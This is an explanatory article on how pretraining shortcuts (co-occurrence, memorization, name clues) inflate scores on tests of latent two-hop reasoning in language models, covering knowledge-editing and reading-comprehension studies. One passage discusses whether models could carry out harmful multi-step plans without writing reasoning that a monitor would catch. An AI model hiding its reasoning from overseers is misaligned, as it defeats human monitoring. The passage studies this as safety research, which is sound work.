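# Shortcuts from pretraining in tests of latent multi-hop reasoning

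## What is latent multi-hop reasoning, and what is a shortcut?

In latent multi-hop reasoning, a language model recalls two or more facts and combines them into an answer without writing down the intermediate result. Researchers usually study it with questions that need exactly two facts, such as completing the sentence "In the year Scarlett Johansson was born, the Summer Olympics were hosted in" with a country. A person would recall that Johansson was born in 1984, then that Los Angeles hosted the 1984 Games, and would write "the United States". A language model could give the same answer without recalling 1984, because her name and the United States appear together in a lot of text. Researchers call this a shortcut, and a score on questions that allow shortcuts is weak evidence of reasoning.

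Models acquire most of their facts in pretraining, the first and longest stage of their training. A training program runs a very large body of text through the model and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make it better at predicting the next word or piece of a word. The model's facts are stored in the same weights as its grammar, not in a separate table. Given the prompt "The mother of Stevie Wonder is", the model answers "Lula". In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) asked what happens when the prompt leaves out Wonder's name and reads "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". Models can work out the answer when the prompt also states the two facts needed, that Wonder sang "Superstition" and that Lula is his mother. The case at issue here is harder, because the model has to recall both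 facts from its weights.

A model can answer such a question with or without a chain of thought, which is reasoning written out before the final answer. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, use the question of who is married to the performer of "Imagine". With a chain of thought, the model first writes that the performer is John Lennon, and can then use his name in the text to recall his wife. If it has to answer "Yoko Ono" immediately, it must recall both facts inside the network, as the input passes through its layers. The layers run in a fixed order, so the model has to identify Lennon before it reaches the layer that stores the fact about his wife. If it identifies him later, the computation has already passed that layer. This is one reason why a model can know both facts and still fail to combine them.

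### The notation

A single-hop fact links two entities by one relation. The usual notation treats the relation as a function, so that r(e) = e′ reads "the relation r takes the entity e to the entity e′". That only works if there is one right value, and Yang and colleagues therefore keep to facts where the second entity is the only one or clearly the best known. A two-hop question chains two of these facts:

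r1(e1) = e2

r2(e2) = e3

The question gives e1, r1 and r2, and asks for e3 = r2(r1(e1)). The entity in the question, e1, is the head entity; e2 is the bridge entity, which the question describes but does not name; e3 is the answer entity. For the Olympics question:

birth year (Scarlett Johansson) = 1984

host country of the Summer Olympics (1984) = United States

The relation r2 goes directly from the year to the country, without a separate step for the city, Los Angeles. One could split r2 into year to city and city to country and count three hops, so the number of hops depends partly on how the question writer divides the relations.

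### The routes to a right answer

The tests are meant to detect whether a model composes the two facts. A model that does this arrives at 1984, uses it to look up the host, and answers "the United States".

A subject–object shortcut links the subject directly to the answer, without using the intermediate entity. Johansson was born in New York and has made her career in American films, so text about her often mentions the United States. If the model learned that association in pretraining, her name alone may be enough to produce the answer, regardless of the rest of the question. The evidence that models use such associations comes later.

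A model using a relation–object shortcut would ignore Johansson's name and complete the phrase about the Olympics with the most common host. It would be right here too, because the United States has hosted the Summer Games more often than any other country (in 1904, 1932, 1984 and 1996). *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's `Factual' Predictions* (2022) distinguishes the two kinds of association for single facts by counting how often a subject and object occur together, and treating separately how often an object occurs with the wording that expresses the relation.

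*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) checks for much the same distinction by deleting parts of the prompt. For the prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the correct answer is Yoko Ono. If the model still gives that answer when the song is deleted ("The spouse of the performer is"), it is probably just producing a popular name. If it gives that answer when only the first relation is deleted ("The spouse of Imagine is"), the link between the song and Ono was enough by itself to produce it.

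Sometimes the head entity's name reveals the bridge entity. If a question asks for the capital of the state that is home to the University of Washington, the model can take "Washington" from the name and answer "Olympia" without having stored the university's location. The same shortcut would fail for Miami University, which is in Ohio. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) includes an extreme case in a task that goes from a product to its maker to the place where the maker has its headquarters. The Toyota Alphard is made by Toyota, which has its headquarters in the city of Toyota, so copying one word from the question gets both hops right.

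The last route is memorization. The pretraining data may include a sentence that already combines the two facts, such as a magazine item noting that Johansson was born in the year America hosted the Olympics. A model that saw the sentence often enough can recall it as one fact. Balesni and colleagues think such memorized answers could account for much, though not all, of models' success without a chain of thought. They add that nobody can filter documents well enough at pretraining scale to determine how much.

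A model may not need a stored sentence to take a shortcut. Biran and colleagues point out that it could treat "spouse of the performer of" as a single relation and go straight from the song to the spouse. According to *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026), it is still unclear whether models break a question into hops internally or encode the composed relation as a single unit.

The word "shortcut" is used more loosely in the wider literature than in this list. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of work on multi-step reasoning, applies it to any statistical regularity or surface rule that imitates reasoning, including a habit of treating arithmetic operations as if their order did not matter. For two-hop questions, it is more useful to define a shortcut narrowly, as a way to get the right answer that uses only part of the question and skips the bridge entity. Recalling a ready-made sentence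 and reading "Washington" off a university's name also spoil a test, but they don't quite fit this definition. In the first case the model may use the whole question to find the sentence, and in the second it does form the bridge entity.

### Why the Johansson question is a bad test item

The problem with the Olympics question is that its answer, the United States, is also the country where Johansson was born. A model could reach that answer by composing the facts, by associating her name with the country, or by guessing the most common host. It could even answer correctly with the wrong birth year. If it thought she was born in 1996, it would arrive at the Atlanta Games, which were also in the United States.

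Most of the shortcut disappears if the question is about Emma Stone instead. She is also an American film actress, but she was born in 1988, when Seoul hosted the Olympics, so the right answer is South Korea. Neither her name nor the wording about the Olympics suggests that answer, and a model that relied on either association would probably answer "the United States" and be wrong. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* includes a question whose subject and answer are even less closely related. The question is which element has the atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. He died at 86, and element 86 is radon, which biographies of him have no particular reason to mention. SOCRATES, a benchmark designed to exclude shortcuts, is based on choosing questions whose subject and answer have little connection.

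### Latent composability and the compositionality gap

A model can get a two-hop question wrong because it lacks one of the facts, or because it has both and doesn't combine them. Raw accuracy counts these failures together. Latent composability separates them by including only two-hop questions whose single-hop facts the model knows, meaning that it answers the single-hop questions correctly when asked directly. It is the share of these two-hop questions that the model answers correctly without written steps.

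Here are invented results for 100 two-hop questions.

| Single-hop questions answered correctly | Two-hop answer right | Two-hop answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 18 | 42 | 60 |
| Only the first | 3 | 17 | 20 |
| Only the second | 4 | 11 | 15 |
| Neither | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| All questions | 26 | 74 | 100 |

Accuracy is 26%. Latent composability uses only the "Both" row, which gives 18/60, or 30%. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) uses the same ratio without that name and describes it as the fraction of two-hop answers that are right when both one-hop answers are right.

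The other rows include eight cases in which the invented model gave the right answer but failed at least one of the single-hop questions. Unless the model knew the facts and failed those questions because they were badly worded, it did not reach those eight answers by composing two known facts.

Ofir Press and colleagues introduced an older measure, the compositionality gap. It is the share of two-hop questions that a model gets wrong, counting only those for which it answers both single-hop questions correctly. In the table that is 42/60, or 70%. Over the same questions, this gap and composability add up to one, so a gap of 70% and a composability of 30% are the same result. The denominator matters, because dividing the 42 failures by all 100 questions would give 42%. Khandelwal and Pavlick word their definition as a proportion of examples, but the gap they plot is a proportion of the examples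 for which the model solves all the hops, so it also adds up to one with composability.

In their results for models released around 2024, the gap over four tasks with 100 examples each fell from 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% for the largest. It did not shrink between the 70-billion-parameter model and the instruction-tuned one with 405 billion. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) still starts from the same failure, in which a model stores that A leads to B and that B leads to C but often does not infer that A leads to C.

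Both measures ignore how the model reaches its answer, so shortcuts make both look better. Suppose that in 12 of the 18 successes in the top row, the model gives the same right answer when the tester removes the head entity. Those 12 questions cannot show composition, so the tester should exclude them. That leaves 6 successes in 48 questions, which lowers composability from 30% to 12.5% and widens the gap from 70% to 87.5%.

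### What a right answer leaves open

Every route in the list ends in the same answer, "the United States", so the answer alone doesn't show which route the model took. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that accuracy on final answers is not enough to identify the process behind them. It distinguishes memorization (near-exact reproduction of text), comprehension (learned association) and reasoning. To count as reasoning under its definition, a system must use what it has found so far to choose its next step and decide when to stop, so two lookups in a fixed order would not qualify. In "latent multi-hop reasoning", "reasoning" means only that the model recalled the facts and combined them.

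Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for traces of the intermediate step in a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, counting only examples it got right, and found them on some tasks but not others. When the model had to find a word's antonym and translate it into Spanish, the antonym showed up clearly in the middle layers. When it had to give the birth year of a film's director, they could not decode any sign of the director before the year appeared. Across tasks, accuracy was only weakly related to whether the intermediate step was visible (r² = 0.22).

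A single answer may also come from more than one route. Yang and colleagues expect a model's prediction to be the sum of several processes, from shallow matching of words that occur together to actual multi-hop recall. If so, the association between Johansson and the United States could strengthen an answer that the model was also composing, and it may not be possible to say which of the two produced it.

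### Why the route matters

The most practical reason is that developers sometimes want to correct one fact in a trained model without retraining it. Suppose an editor changed Johansson's stored birth year to 1988. If the model composes, its answer to the Olympics question should change to South Korea. If it relies on her association with the United States, the answer will stay the same, and the edit will have made the model inconsistent. Yang and colleagues conclude that if models recall complex facts whole, editing the simple ones will never be enough. *Opening the Black Box* describes research that traced such failures to "shortcut neurons", which encode a direct link between the first and last entities.

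Written reasoning also takes extra computation, since the model has to generate every word of it. A model that reliably composed facts in its weights would need less of it. Khandelwal and Pavlick allowed two reasoning models up to 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to think about questions whose answers are a few tokens long. The reasoning did help. The gap was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, a reasoning model of the same generation, though they caution that nobody outside OpenAI can tell exactly what made the difference.

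Tests of latent reasoning also help show how much of a model's computation appears in its written reasoning. Balesni and colleagues chose two-hop questions because they are about as simple as multi-step reasoning gets. If models cannot answer even these without writing out the steps, a harmful plan with many steps probably has to appear in the text as well, where a person or a monitoring program could catch it. Otherwise, the text may leave out some of the reasoning. Shortcuts lead a test to overestimate hidden reasoning, because it counts answers reached by shortcut as evidence of that reasoning. Balesni and colleagues warn that a test can also underestimate it, since one that removes every shortcut by using artificial facts may be so unlike ordinary training that the model fails for that reason alone.

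## How do direct associations form in pretraining, and do models use them?

In pretraining, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token at each position in a text. The training program computes a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually comes next, and adjusts the weights to reduce that penalty. The penalty doesn't depend on why the token comes next. Using anything earlier in the text that makes the token easier to predict lowers the penalty, so the model learns to use it.

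As an invented example, suppose a magazine article mentions Scarlett Johansson and its next words are "the United States". A model that ignores her name gives those words a probability of 0.1, for a penalty (the negative natural log of the probability) of 2.3. If using her name raises the probability to 0.4, the penalty drops to 0.9. The article might be about where she was born, where her latest film opened or where she pays tax. These are different relations, but in each case linking her name directly to the country lowers the penalty.

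A subject–object shortcut requires only such a link. Establishing whether a model uses the link to answer the Olympics question is a separate and much harder problem.

### Learning the words without the fact

Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, taught models invented facts using two kinds of text. The facts came in 20 pairs. In one pair, the capital of Andoria is Copperton, and Copperton is famous for its lion. "Narrative" text stated each fact outright, in ten wordings. "Referencing" text required the reader to infer the fact. For example, a passage might give three cities a colour each and then identify Andoria's capital only by its colour. Andoria then appears alongside the wrong cities as often as alongside Copperton, so co-occurrence doesn't help to predict the answer.

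To find out what the models had learned, they compared two probabilities:

negation ratio = p("Copperton" | "The capital city of Andoria is") / p("Copperton" | "The capital city of Andoria is not")

A model that has learned the fact should have a ratio well above 1. After training on narrative text, the models had a ratio close to 1, although they strongly favored Copperton over other cities. They had learned to associate the words, and the "not" had little effect. After training on referencing text, the models passed both checks.

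Models trained in the two ways performed almost the same on direct questions but very differently on two-hop questions, such as which animal Andoria's capital is famous for.

| Model | Direct questions, narrative | Direct questions, referencing | Two-hop, narrative | Two-hop, referencing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 100% | 38.8% | 92.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 100% | 97.5% | 35.0% | 91.2% |
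| Gemma 7B | 100% | 95.0% | 36.2% | 81.2% |

So a model can learn a link well enough to answer a single-hop question and still be unable to use it as an intermediate step. The larger Llama model did no better than the smaller one.

Zhang and colleagues then located the new knowledge by resetting layers to their values before the training. Direct answers depended mainly on the middle layers after training on narrative text, but they depended on the lowest third after training on referencing text. This may partly explain the difference in two-hop scores, since more layers remain to use a fact when the model retrieves it early.

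They suggest that models learn weakly from narrative text because co-occurrence is quicker to learn and minimizes the training loss, leaving no error to drive further learning. To test this, they trained on narrative text, reset the upper two thirds of the layers, and trained on the same text again. Two-hop accuracy rose from 38.8% to 51.2% for the 8B model and from 35.0% to 46.2% for the 70B model. This supports the explanation, though both scores are still far below those for referencing text.

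The effect was also present but smaller for real facts recently added to Wikipedia. Rewriting these facts as referencing text raised the 8B model's multi-hop accuracy from 61.3% to 74.6%.

All of this concerns fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a small amount of text. Pretraining presents a well-known fact in far more than ten ways, and some of those may work like referencing text. But there is some evidence that the problem survives pretraining. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) examines 1,302 facts about who wrote a work, all of which the model Qwen2.5-7B can give correctly when asked. At the end of "was written by", the author's name was among the ten words that the model's internal state most favoured in 78% of cases. In "The person who wrote … died in", where the author is the bridge entity, the name was among the top ten in at most 0.1% of cases.

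### Frequency and single facts

Researchers can count how often two entities appear together in the pretraining text and compare the counts with the model's answers. Kang and Choi (2023) did this in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models* for GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, and three smaller GPT-Neo models. All four were trained on the Pile, a public 800-gigabyte text collection. The questions covered 41 relations, including capitals, birthplaces and owners.

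They also scored a baseline that uses no language model. For each question, it considers only the answers that fit the relation and picks the one that appears in the most documents with the subject. It got about 60% of the facts right, matching GPT-J under the same restriction. A model could therefore score well on such questions having learned only which words appear together.

GPT-J's errors are more informative than its correct answers. Asked who owns Bell Labs, it answered Google, which appears with Bell Labs in 5,167 documents in the Pile. The correct answer, Nokia, appears with Bell Labs in 1,744. It also said Tim Mitchell was born in London (246 documents) instead of Detroit (19). In 38% of GPT-J's errors, the wrong answer appeared with the subject more often than the correct one did. This share rose to 95% for facts whose subject and correct answer almost never appear together in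 the Pile.

That last figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because when the right answer hardly ever appears with the subject, almost any wrong answer will co-occur with the subject more often. The answers GPT-J gave instead are better evidence. Even for the rarest facts, they had an average probability of 0.26 of appearing in a document that mentions the subject, compared with 0.01 for the right answers.

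Fine-tuning raised accuracy, but models still did better on facts with higher co-occurrence. Kang and Choi also removed the facts with the highest co-occurrence from the fine-tuning set. The model then memorized more of the rare facts in that set but did no better on rare facts outside it. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose training data OpenAI has not released, they used the Pile as a proxy corpus and found that accuracy again rose with co-occurrence.

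*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) finds a similar relationship in OLMo, a model whose training data is public. It finds that the frequency of a fact strongly predicts whether the model recalls it, and that this holds from early in training.

None of these correlations proves that a model answers from co-occurrence. If two entities appear together in many documents, many of those documents probably state the fact that connects them, so a model that learned facts from seeing them stated would also do best on the frequent ones. The link between co-occurrence and performance can also change during training. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) reports that models learning to connect words with things in a described scene tracked co-occurrence at first and later improved in ways that co-occurrence did not explain. That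 study is about word meaning, so it is only weak evidence about how models learn facts.

### From correlation to cause

One could test directly whether a model's answers depend on how often two entities appear together in the training text by changing that frequency, retraining the model and seeing whether its answers change. This is too expensive for a large model, so Yanai Elazar and colleagues estimated the effect from existing models in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's `Factual' Predictions*.

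Their approach compares objects that are as similar as possible, except that one of them appears with the subject most often. In their corpus, Apple's browser Safari appears in 269 sentences with Apple and 256 with Google, so the counts are nearly equal but Apple ranks first. If ranking first makes a model more likely to answer "Apple" regardless of the prompt, the model is relying on co-occurrence.

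To test whether a model follows co-occurrence whatever the sentence asks, they wrote 194 sentence templates that call for the same type of answer but express a different relation. For example, they paired "Safari is a product of" with "Safari was sold to". A model that follows co-occurrence would also complete "Paris is not the capital of" with "France".

Let H be 1 if an object is the subject's most frequent companion and 0 if it isn't. Let C be the range into which their co-occurrence count falls (up to 1, 10, 100 or 1,000, or above 1,000), and let Y be 1 if the model predicts that object. The estimate is then

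P(Y = 1 | do(H = h)) = Σ_c P(Y = 1 | H = h, C = c) · P(C = c)

where do(H = h) means setting H to h by intervention, as opposed to finding it at that value. The sum compares cases within each range of counts and then averages over the ranges, so that a difference in overall frequency doesn't pass for an effect of H. The causal effect is the value for h = 1 minus the value for h = 0.

For BERT-base, an older model that fills in blanks, the subject–object effect was 18.5 percentage points. The relation–object effect, measured by whether the object was the one that most often followed the sentence's wording, was 12.4 points. Having the exact sentence in the training text had an effect of only 3.0 points. Twenty-five versions of BERT trained from different random starting points gave similar results. In a version of RoBERTa, a related model, that Elazar and colleagues trained themselves, the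 relation–object effect was larger, at 16.6 points compared with 5.8 for subject–object. So models that learned from the same text can differ in which shortcut has the larger effect.

The subject–object effect also differs between relations. Averaged over the 25 BERT models, it was 57.6 points for capitals and 1.9 for places of birth. An average over relations therefore gives little information about any particular question.

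As a check, models with random weights showed almost no subject–object effect, and a hypothetical model that always gave the right answer would have scored 0.2. The estimates are biased if the analysis omits anything that affects both the co-occurrence and the prediction, and nobody can test whether it does. Still, the analysis is stronger evidence that models use direct associations than a plain correlation would be, at least for single facts and for this type of model.

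### When the two ends of a chain meet

In a two-hop question, the entities that matter are the first and last in the chain, and the text may never state how they are related. *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models* (Ju, Chen and colleagues, 2024) counted how often these two entities appear together for 3,000 questions, 1,000 each with two, three and four hops. The questions came from *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark built from chains of facts in the database Wikidata.

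In more than two thirds of them, the head entity and the answer appear together somewhere in English Wikipedia. The counts range from zero to tens of thousands:

| Question | Head entity and answer | Wikipedia | Dolma sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizenship of Twitter's CEO | Twitter, United States | 35,435 | 205,862 |
| Headquarters of Fanta's maker | Fanta, Atlanta | 25,834 | 72,910 |
| Head of state of Jerry Rivers's country | Jerry Rivers, Donald Trump | 0 | 0 |

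The United States is closely associated with Twitter, so a model can answer the first question without identifying the CEO. The third gives it no such help. (The Fanta figure seems high for a soft drink. A search for the bare letters would also match "Fantasy", which may have inflated it.)

Wikipedia and Dolma, a public text collection, are both proxies for the tested models' training data. Ju and colleagues sampled about 10 billion tokens from Dolma. The counts from the two sources have a correlation of 0.74, which is some reassurance that the choice of corpus doesn't determine the result.

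Appearing together once in an encyclopedia is a lenient criterion for a link, however. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) uses a stricter one, with models whose training facts are fully known. It counts a two-hop question as open to the shortcut only if a single training fact links the head entity directly to the answer. This held for 528 of 6,133 held-out questions, so a model could have answered at most 8.6% of them through such links. The datasets differ too much to compare this figure directly with the two thirds in MQuAKE, but the share clearly depends heavily on how "linked" is defined.

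### Shared neurons

Ju and colleagues then looked inside GPT-J. If the model composes facts, they reasoned, a multi-hop question should use many of the same neurons as the single-hop questions that make it up. If it takes a shortcut, it should use different ones. (A neuron is one of the many small units in a network's layers, each of which outputs a number.)

They identified the relevant neurons with an existing method called knowledge neurons. It raises a neuron's value from zero to its normal level in m = 20 steps and adds up how strongly the probability of the correct answer responds along the way:

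Attr(w) = (w̄ / m) · Σ_{k=1..m} ∂P(k·w̄/m) / ∂w

Here w̄ is the neuron's normal value, and P is the probability of the correct answer when the neuron has the value in brackets. A neuron counts as crucial if its score exceeds a threshold, usually 0.2. The overlap is

O = |N_single ∩ N_multi| / |N_single|

where N_single is the set of crucial neurons for the single-hop questions and N_multi the set for the multi-hop question. The results, in percent, separate questions whose end entities co-occur more than ten times from the rest. A few-shot prompt shows the model some example questions with their answers and no reasoning.

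| Threshold | Few-shot, 10 or fewer | Few-shot, more than 10 | Chain of thought, 10 or fewer | Chain of thought, more than 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.09 | 2.40 | 3.01 | 2.73 |
| 0.2 | 3.41 | 2.89 | 3.61 | 3.46 |
| 0.3 | 7.67 | 6.76 | 8.08 | 7.82 |

The overlap is lower for the frequent pairs in every row, with either kind of prompt, as the shortcut explanation predicts. Chain of thought gives more overlap than few-shot prompting in five of the six comparisons. Ju and colleagues conclude that models prefer shortcuts unless the prompt makes them write out the steps.

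The overlaps are very small, but O has a low ceiling, so an overlap of 3% does not mean that the model composes 3% of the time. The single-hop questions together activate roughly ten times as many neurons as the multi-hop question, so O could not get much above 10% even if every multi-hop neuron were also a single-hop neuron. (The paper defines N_single as the intersection of the sets for the individual hops, but a set that large looks more like their union.) With 1,000 single-hop neurons, the difference between 3.41% and 2.89% would be about five neurons.

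The chain-of-thought results are another reason for caution, because the overlap is only about 3.5% even when the model writes out its reasoning before answering. If writing the steps barely changes the overlap, a low value in the few-shot condition can't be strong evidence that the model skipped them. Crucial neurons may also reflect vocabulary and grammar, as Ju and colleagues acknowledge. The remaining evidence is a small, consistent difference between frequent and rare pairs, which is again a correlation with frequency.

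### Editing one link

Knowledge editing, which changes a few of a model's weights to correct one fact, offers a more direct test. In Ju and colleagues' example, a model answers that the next Olympic Games will take place in Asia. It could have recalled that Japan is the host and that Japan is in Asia, or it could have used a direct link between the Olympics and Asia.

As with Johansson's birth year, changing one fact makes the two routes give different answers. If an editor changes the host to France, composing the facts should give "Europe", while the direct link still gives "Asia".

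Zhong and colleagues created MQuAKE to test whether edits carry over in this way. They kept only chains in which GPT-J could recall every fact, then changed one to four of the facts and worked out the new answer. In one chain, the edits make James Watt the creator of the film character WALL-E and move Watt's employer, the University of Glasgow, to Beijing. The question asks where the creator's employer is headquartered, so the correct answer becomes "Beijing". Each case has three wordings of its question, and a model passes if it answers any of them correctly.

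GPT-J passed 40.5% of the cases before editing and 7.0% to 8.0% after editing with three established methods: ROME, which rewrites one layer; MEMIT, which spreads the change over several; and MEND, which uses a second network to compute the change. The edits had mostly worked. With MEMIT, the model recalled 96.2% of the new facts when asked directly.

A drop like that could equally come from shortcuts or from edits that the model can repeat but not use, as with the narrative text about Andoria. Ju and colleagues therefore sorted the failures by what the model answered. If it got any single-hop question wrong, they counted the edit as failed. If it got them all right but still gave the old multi-hop answer, they counted it as a shortcut failure. Any other wrong answer went into a third group.

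With GPT-J, 14.6% to 19.2% of cases had at least one shortcut failure among the three wordings, depending on the editor. With Llama 2 7B, the range was 21.0% to 24.1%. The paper summarizes this as about 20% of failures, but its results give percentages of all edited cases. In 9.2% to 11.9% of cases, all three wordings produced the old answer. Wrong answers from the third group were roughly two to three times as common as shortcut failures, so shortcuts explain only part of the collapse.

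The cases with three shortcut failures also had the highest average co-occurrence between head entity and answer. This fits the idea that pretraining text supplied the direct link between the two.

An old answer that survives an edit isn't conclusive evidence of a direct association, because a model that composes can also give it. The edit may change the model's answer to "The host of the next Olympics is" but leave the old fact available at another layer, where the longer question retrieves it. The model would then still get from the Olympics to Asia through the bridge entity, Japan. Whether this happens may depend on which hop is edited. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) tests the hops separately, with 240 questions for edits to the first and 359 for edits to the second, and varies which layers are edited.

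### Erasing the shortcut neurons

Ju and colleagues also tried to remove the shortcuts. For questions whose end entities co-occur more than ten times, they found the neurons crucial for all three wordings of each multi-hop question and set those neurons to zero. The table gives the percentages of cases with at least one shortcut failure and with at least one success.

| Model and editor | Shortcut failures, before | Shortcut failures, after | Successes, before | Successes, after |
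|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEND | 25.8 | 25.4 | 29.2 | 29.6 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 18.8 | 17.5 | 13.7 | 15.8 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 25.9 | 22.1 | 12.5 | 14.1 |
| Llama 2, MEND | 31.1 | 21.5 | 25.0 | 23.8 |
| Llama 2, ROME | 32.1 | 25.4 | 17.7 | 19.2 |
| Llama 2, MEMIT | 29.3 | 22.1 | 17.5 | 20.1 |

Zeroing the neurons only slightly changes GPT-J's rate of shortcut failures with two of the editors. For Llama 2, shortcut failures fall by 7 to 10 points, but successes rise by less than 3 points, and with MEND they fall. Removing the old answer mostly doesn't lead the model to give the composed one. Perhaps the model couldn't compose the edited facts in the first place, or zeroing the neurons did other damage.

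Because this experiment intervenes on the model, it provides more than correlational evidence that the erased neurons help produce the old answer. But the method selected neurons that raise the probability of that answer by any route, so erasing them would also make the answer less likely in a model that had reached it through the bridge entity. To identify a shortcut, an experiment would have to show that the old answer disappears while the model's ability to compose stays intact. Interventions on the bridge entity itself, which a later section covers, come closer to that.

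### Newer models

The figure of about 20% can't be assumed to hold for current models, because GPT-J dates from 2021 and Llama 2 from 2023, and both are small by current standards. The figure also comes from a version of the 3,000 questions that Zhong and colleagues corrected in September 2024, after finding that some of its facts conflicted. Research on editing has been slow to move to newer, larger models. *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* (2025) compares editors on MQuAKE with GPT-J, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B, and the 2026 study of rank-one editing still uses GPT-J.

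*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* uses a different check, replacing the head entity with one that has a different bridge entity. After the swap, the unedited model still gave the original answer to 7.9% of the questions. Excluding those questions lowered its accuracy only from 75% to 74%, so answers that ignore the head entity contributed little to its score. However, the swap would not reveal a subject–object shortcut. If a model answers "the United States" because it associates Johansson's name with that answer, replacing the name also removes the association, and the answer may change just as it would if the model had composed the facts.

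## Why could earlier multi-hop tests be passed without multi-hop reasoning?

Multi-hop tests had a shortcut problem before researchers used them to study facts stored in a model's weights. In the earlier tests, a model read several supplied paragraphs and had to combine facts from at least two of them. HotpotQA, released in 2018, has about 113,000 such questions. Crowd workers saw two Wikipedia articles and wrote a question that was supposed to need both. The dataset's makers then added eight similar paragraphs as distractors, which the question writers never saw. In WikiHop, from the same period, the model gets a relation and a head entity and chooses the answer from a list.

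Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, built a model that scored each sentence against the question separately, so it could not combine sentences. The top-scoring sentence contained the answer for 66.1% of WikiHop questions and 57.2% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 6.5% and 5.4% for a sentence picked at random.

One HotpotQA question asks for the city where the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office. A reader is supposed to get from the family to the Oberoi Group, and from there to Delhi. But the text includes the sentence "The Oberoi Group is a hotel company with its head office in Delhi", which repeats so much of the question that matching words is enough. (The percentages are somewhat generous, because finding the right sentence is easier than giving the answer, and some sentences contain several plausible answers.)

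A model could do well on WikiHop without reading the text. Chen and Durrett trained one on only the questions and the lists of candidate answers, and it scored 59.7%. Three published systems that did read the text scored between 56.0% and 64.8%. In one case the question asked for a person's employer, and only one candidate was an organization.

*Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (Min, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) tested a model that answered HotpotQA questions while reading one paragraph at a time. It scored 67.1 out of 100 on F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer. The best published system at the time scored 69.8. Even with each question cut to five words, starting from the question word, the model scored 52.1.

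People could also answer questions without both of the paragraphs they were written for. Graduate students scored 87.4 with all ten paragraphs, and another group scored 82.1 with one of those two removed. Min and colleagues then examined 100 questions of the "bridge" type, in which one entity links the two paragraphs, and found that only 27 needed two hops. Another 35 had weak distractors. One of these asked for the former name of the animal that a certain nature reserve protects, and only one of the ten paragraphs was about an animal. This resembles the relation–object shortcut, since the model can find the answer without knowing which reserve the question is about. Of the remaining questions, 26 could be answered while ignoring part of the wording, 8 had only one hop, and 4 had wrong or ambiguous answers.

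### Changing the text to see what models rely on

A question can allow a shortcut that a model doesn't take. *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts* (Jiang and Bansal, 2019) tested whether models take it by adding text that would mislead a model only if it skipped the first hop. One question asks what a football statistics body voted Kasper Schmeichel's father to be in 1992. A model can find the answer, "World's Best Goalkeeper", by looking for the vote without identifying the father. Jiang and Bansal added a copy of the relevant document with a different person's name and the title "World's Best Defender". The correct answer stayed the same, but a model that only matched words would now find two possible answers.

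With such documents added throughout, the exact-match score of a strong model of the time fell from 42.3% to 26.7%. When the model got a question wrong that it had previously answered correctly, its new answer included text from an added document 96.3% of the time. This is direct evidence that the model had been using the shortcut, though a model that does combine facts, but imperfectly, would probably also get more answers wrong when given extra confusing text.

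Training on the altered documents brought the score back up to 37.7%. The model may have learned to make both hops, but Min and colleagues saw a similar recovery in a model that read only one paragraph at a time. They chose distractors that fooled this model, and its F1 fell from 67.1 to 46.8. After retraining with distractors of this kind, it scored 60.1. It still read only one paragraph at a time, so it must have found other clues.

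### Building better reading tests

*Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (2020) introduced 2WikiMultiHopQA, an early attempt to fix this problem. A single-hop model scored 8.7 F1 points lower on it than on HotpotQA. But *Analyzing the Effectiveness of the Underlying Reasoning Tasks in Multi-hop Question Answering* (Ho, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) found that the new dataset had its own clues. The sentences needed for an answer were often the first in their paragraphs, so a model could learn to look there.

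*MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) combined single-hop questions into multi-hop ones, using only those that passed a test. Suppose a model answers each hop correctly with probability p, and can answer the last hop without the earlier ones with probability r. The probability of answering all k hops correctly is at most pᵏ. If p is 0.9 and there are four hops, that is about 66%, so a model with an r of 0.7 does better by skipping to the last hop. The test designer therefore needs r < pᵏ.

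For a two-hop question made of q1 (answer a1) and q2 (answer a2), their conditions are:

M(q2 with a1 deleted; text) ≠ a2

M(q1; no text) ≠ a1 and M(q2; no text) ≠ a2

Suppose a test asks who succeeded the first president of Namibia. The second hop is "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" If a strong trained model still gives the right successor after the designer deletes Nujoma's name, the designer must remove the question because it doesn't depend on the first hop. In practice, Trivedi and colleagues applied the no-text condition only to the first hop. Their filters kept 74.5% of first-hop questions and 26.5% of second-hop questions.

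The table gives F1 scores for people and for models that lack something they should need to answer the questions. The last row uses a measure from *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* (2020) that estimates how well a model can do without using one supporting fact to select and use the other.

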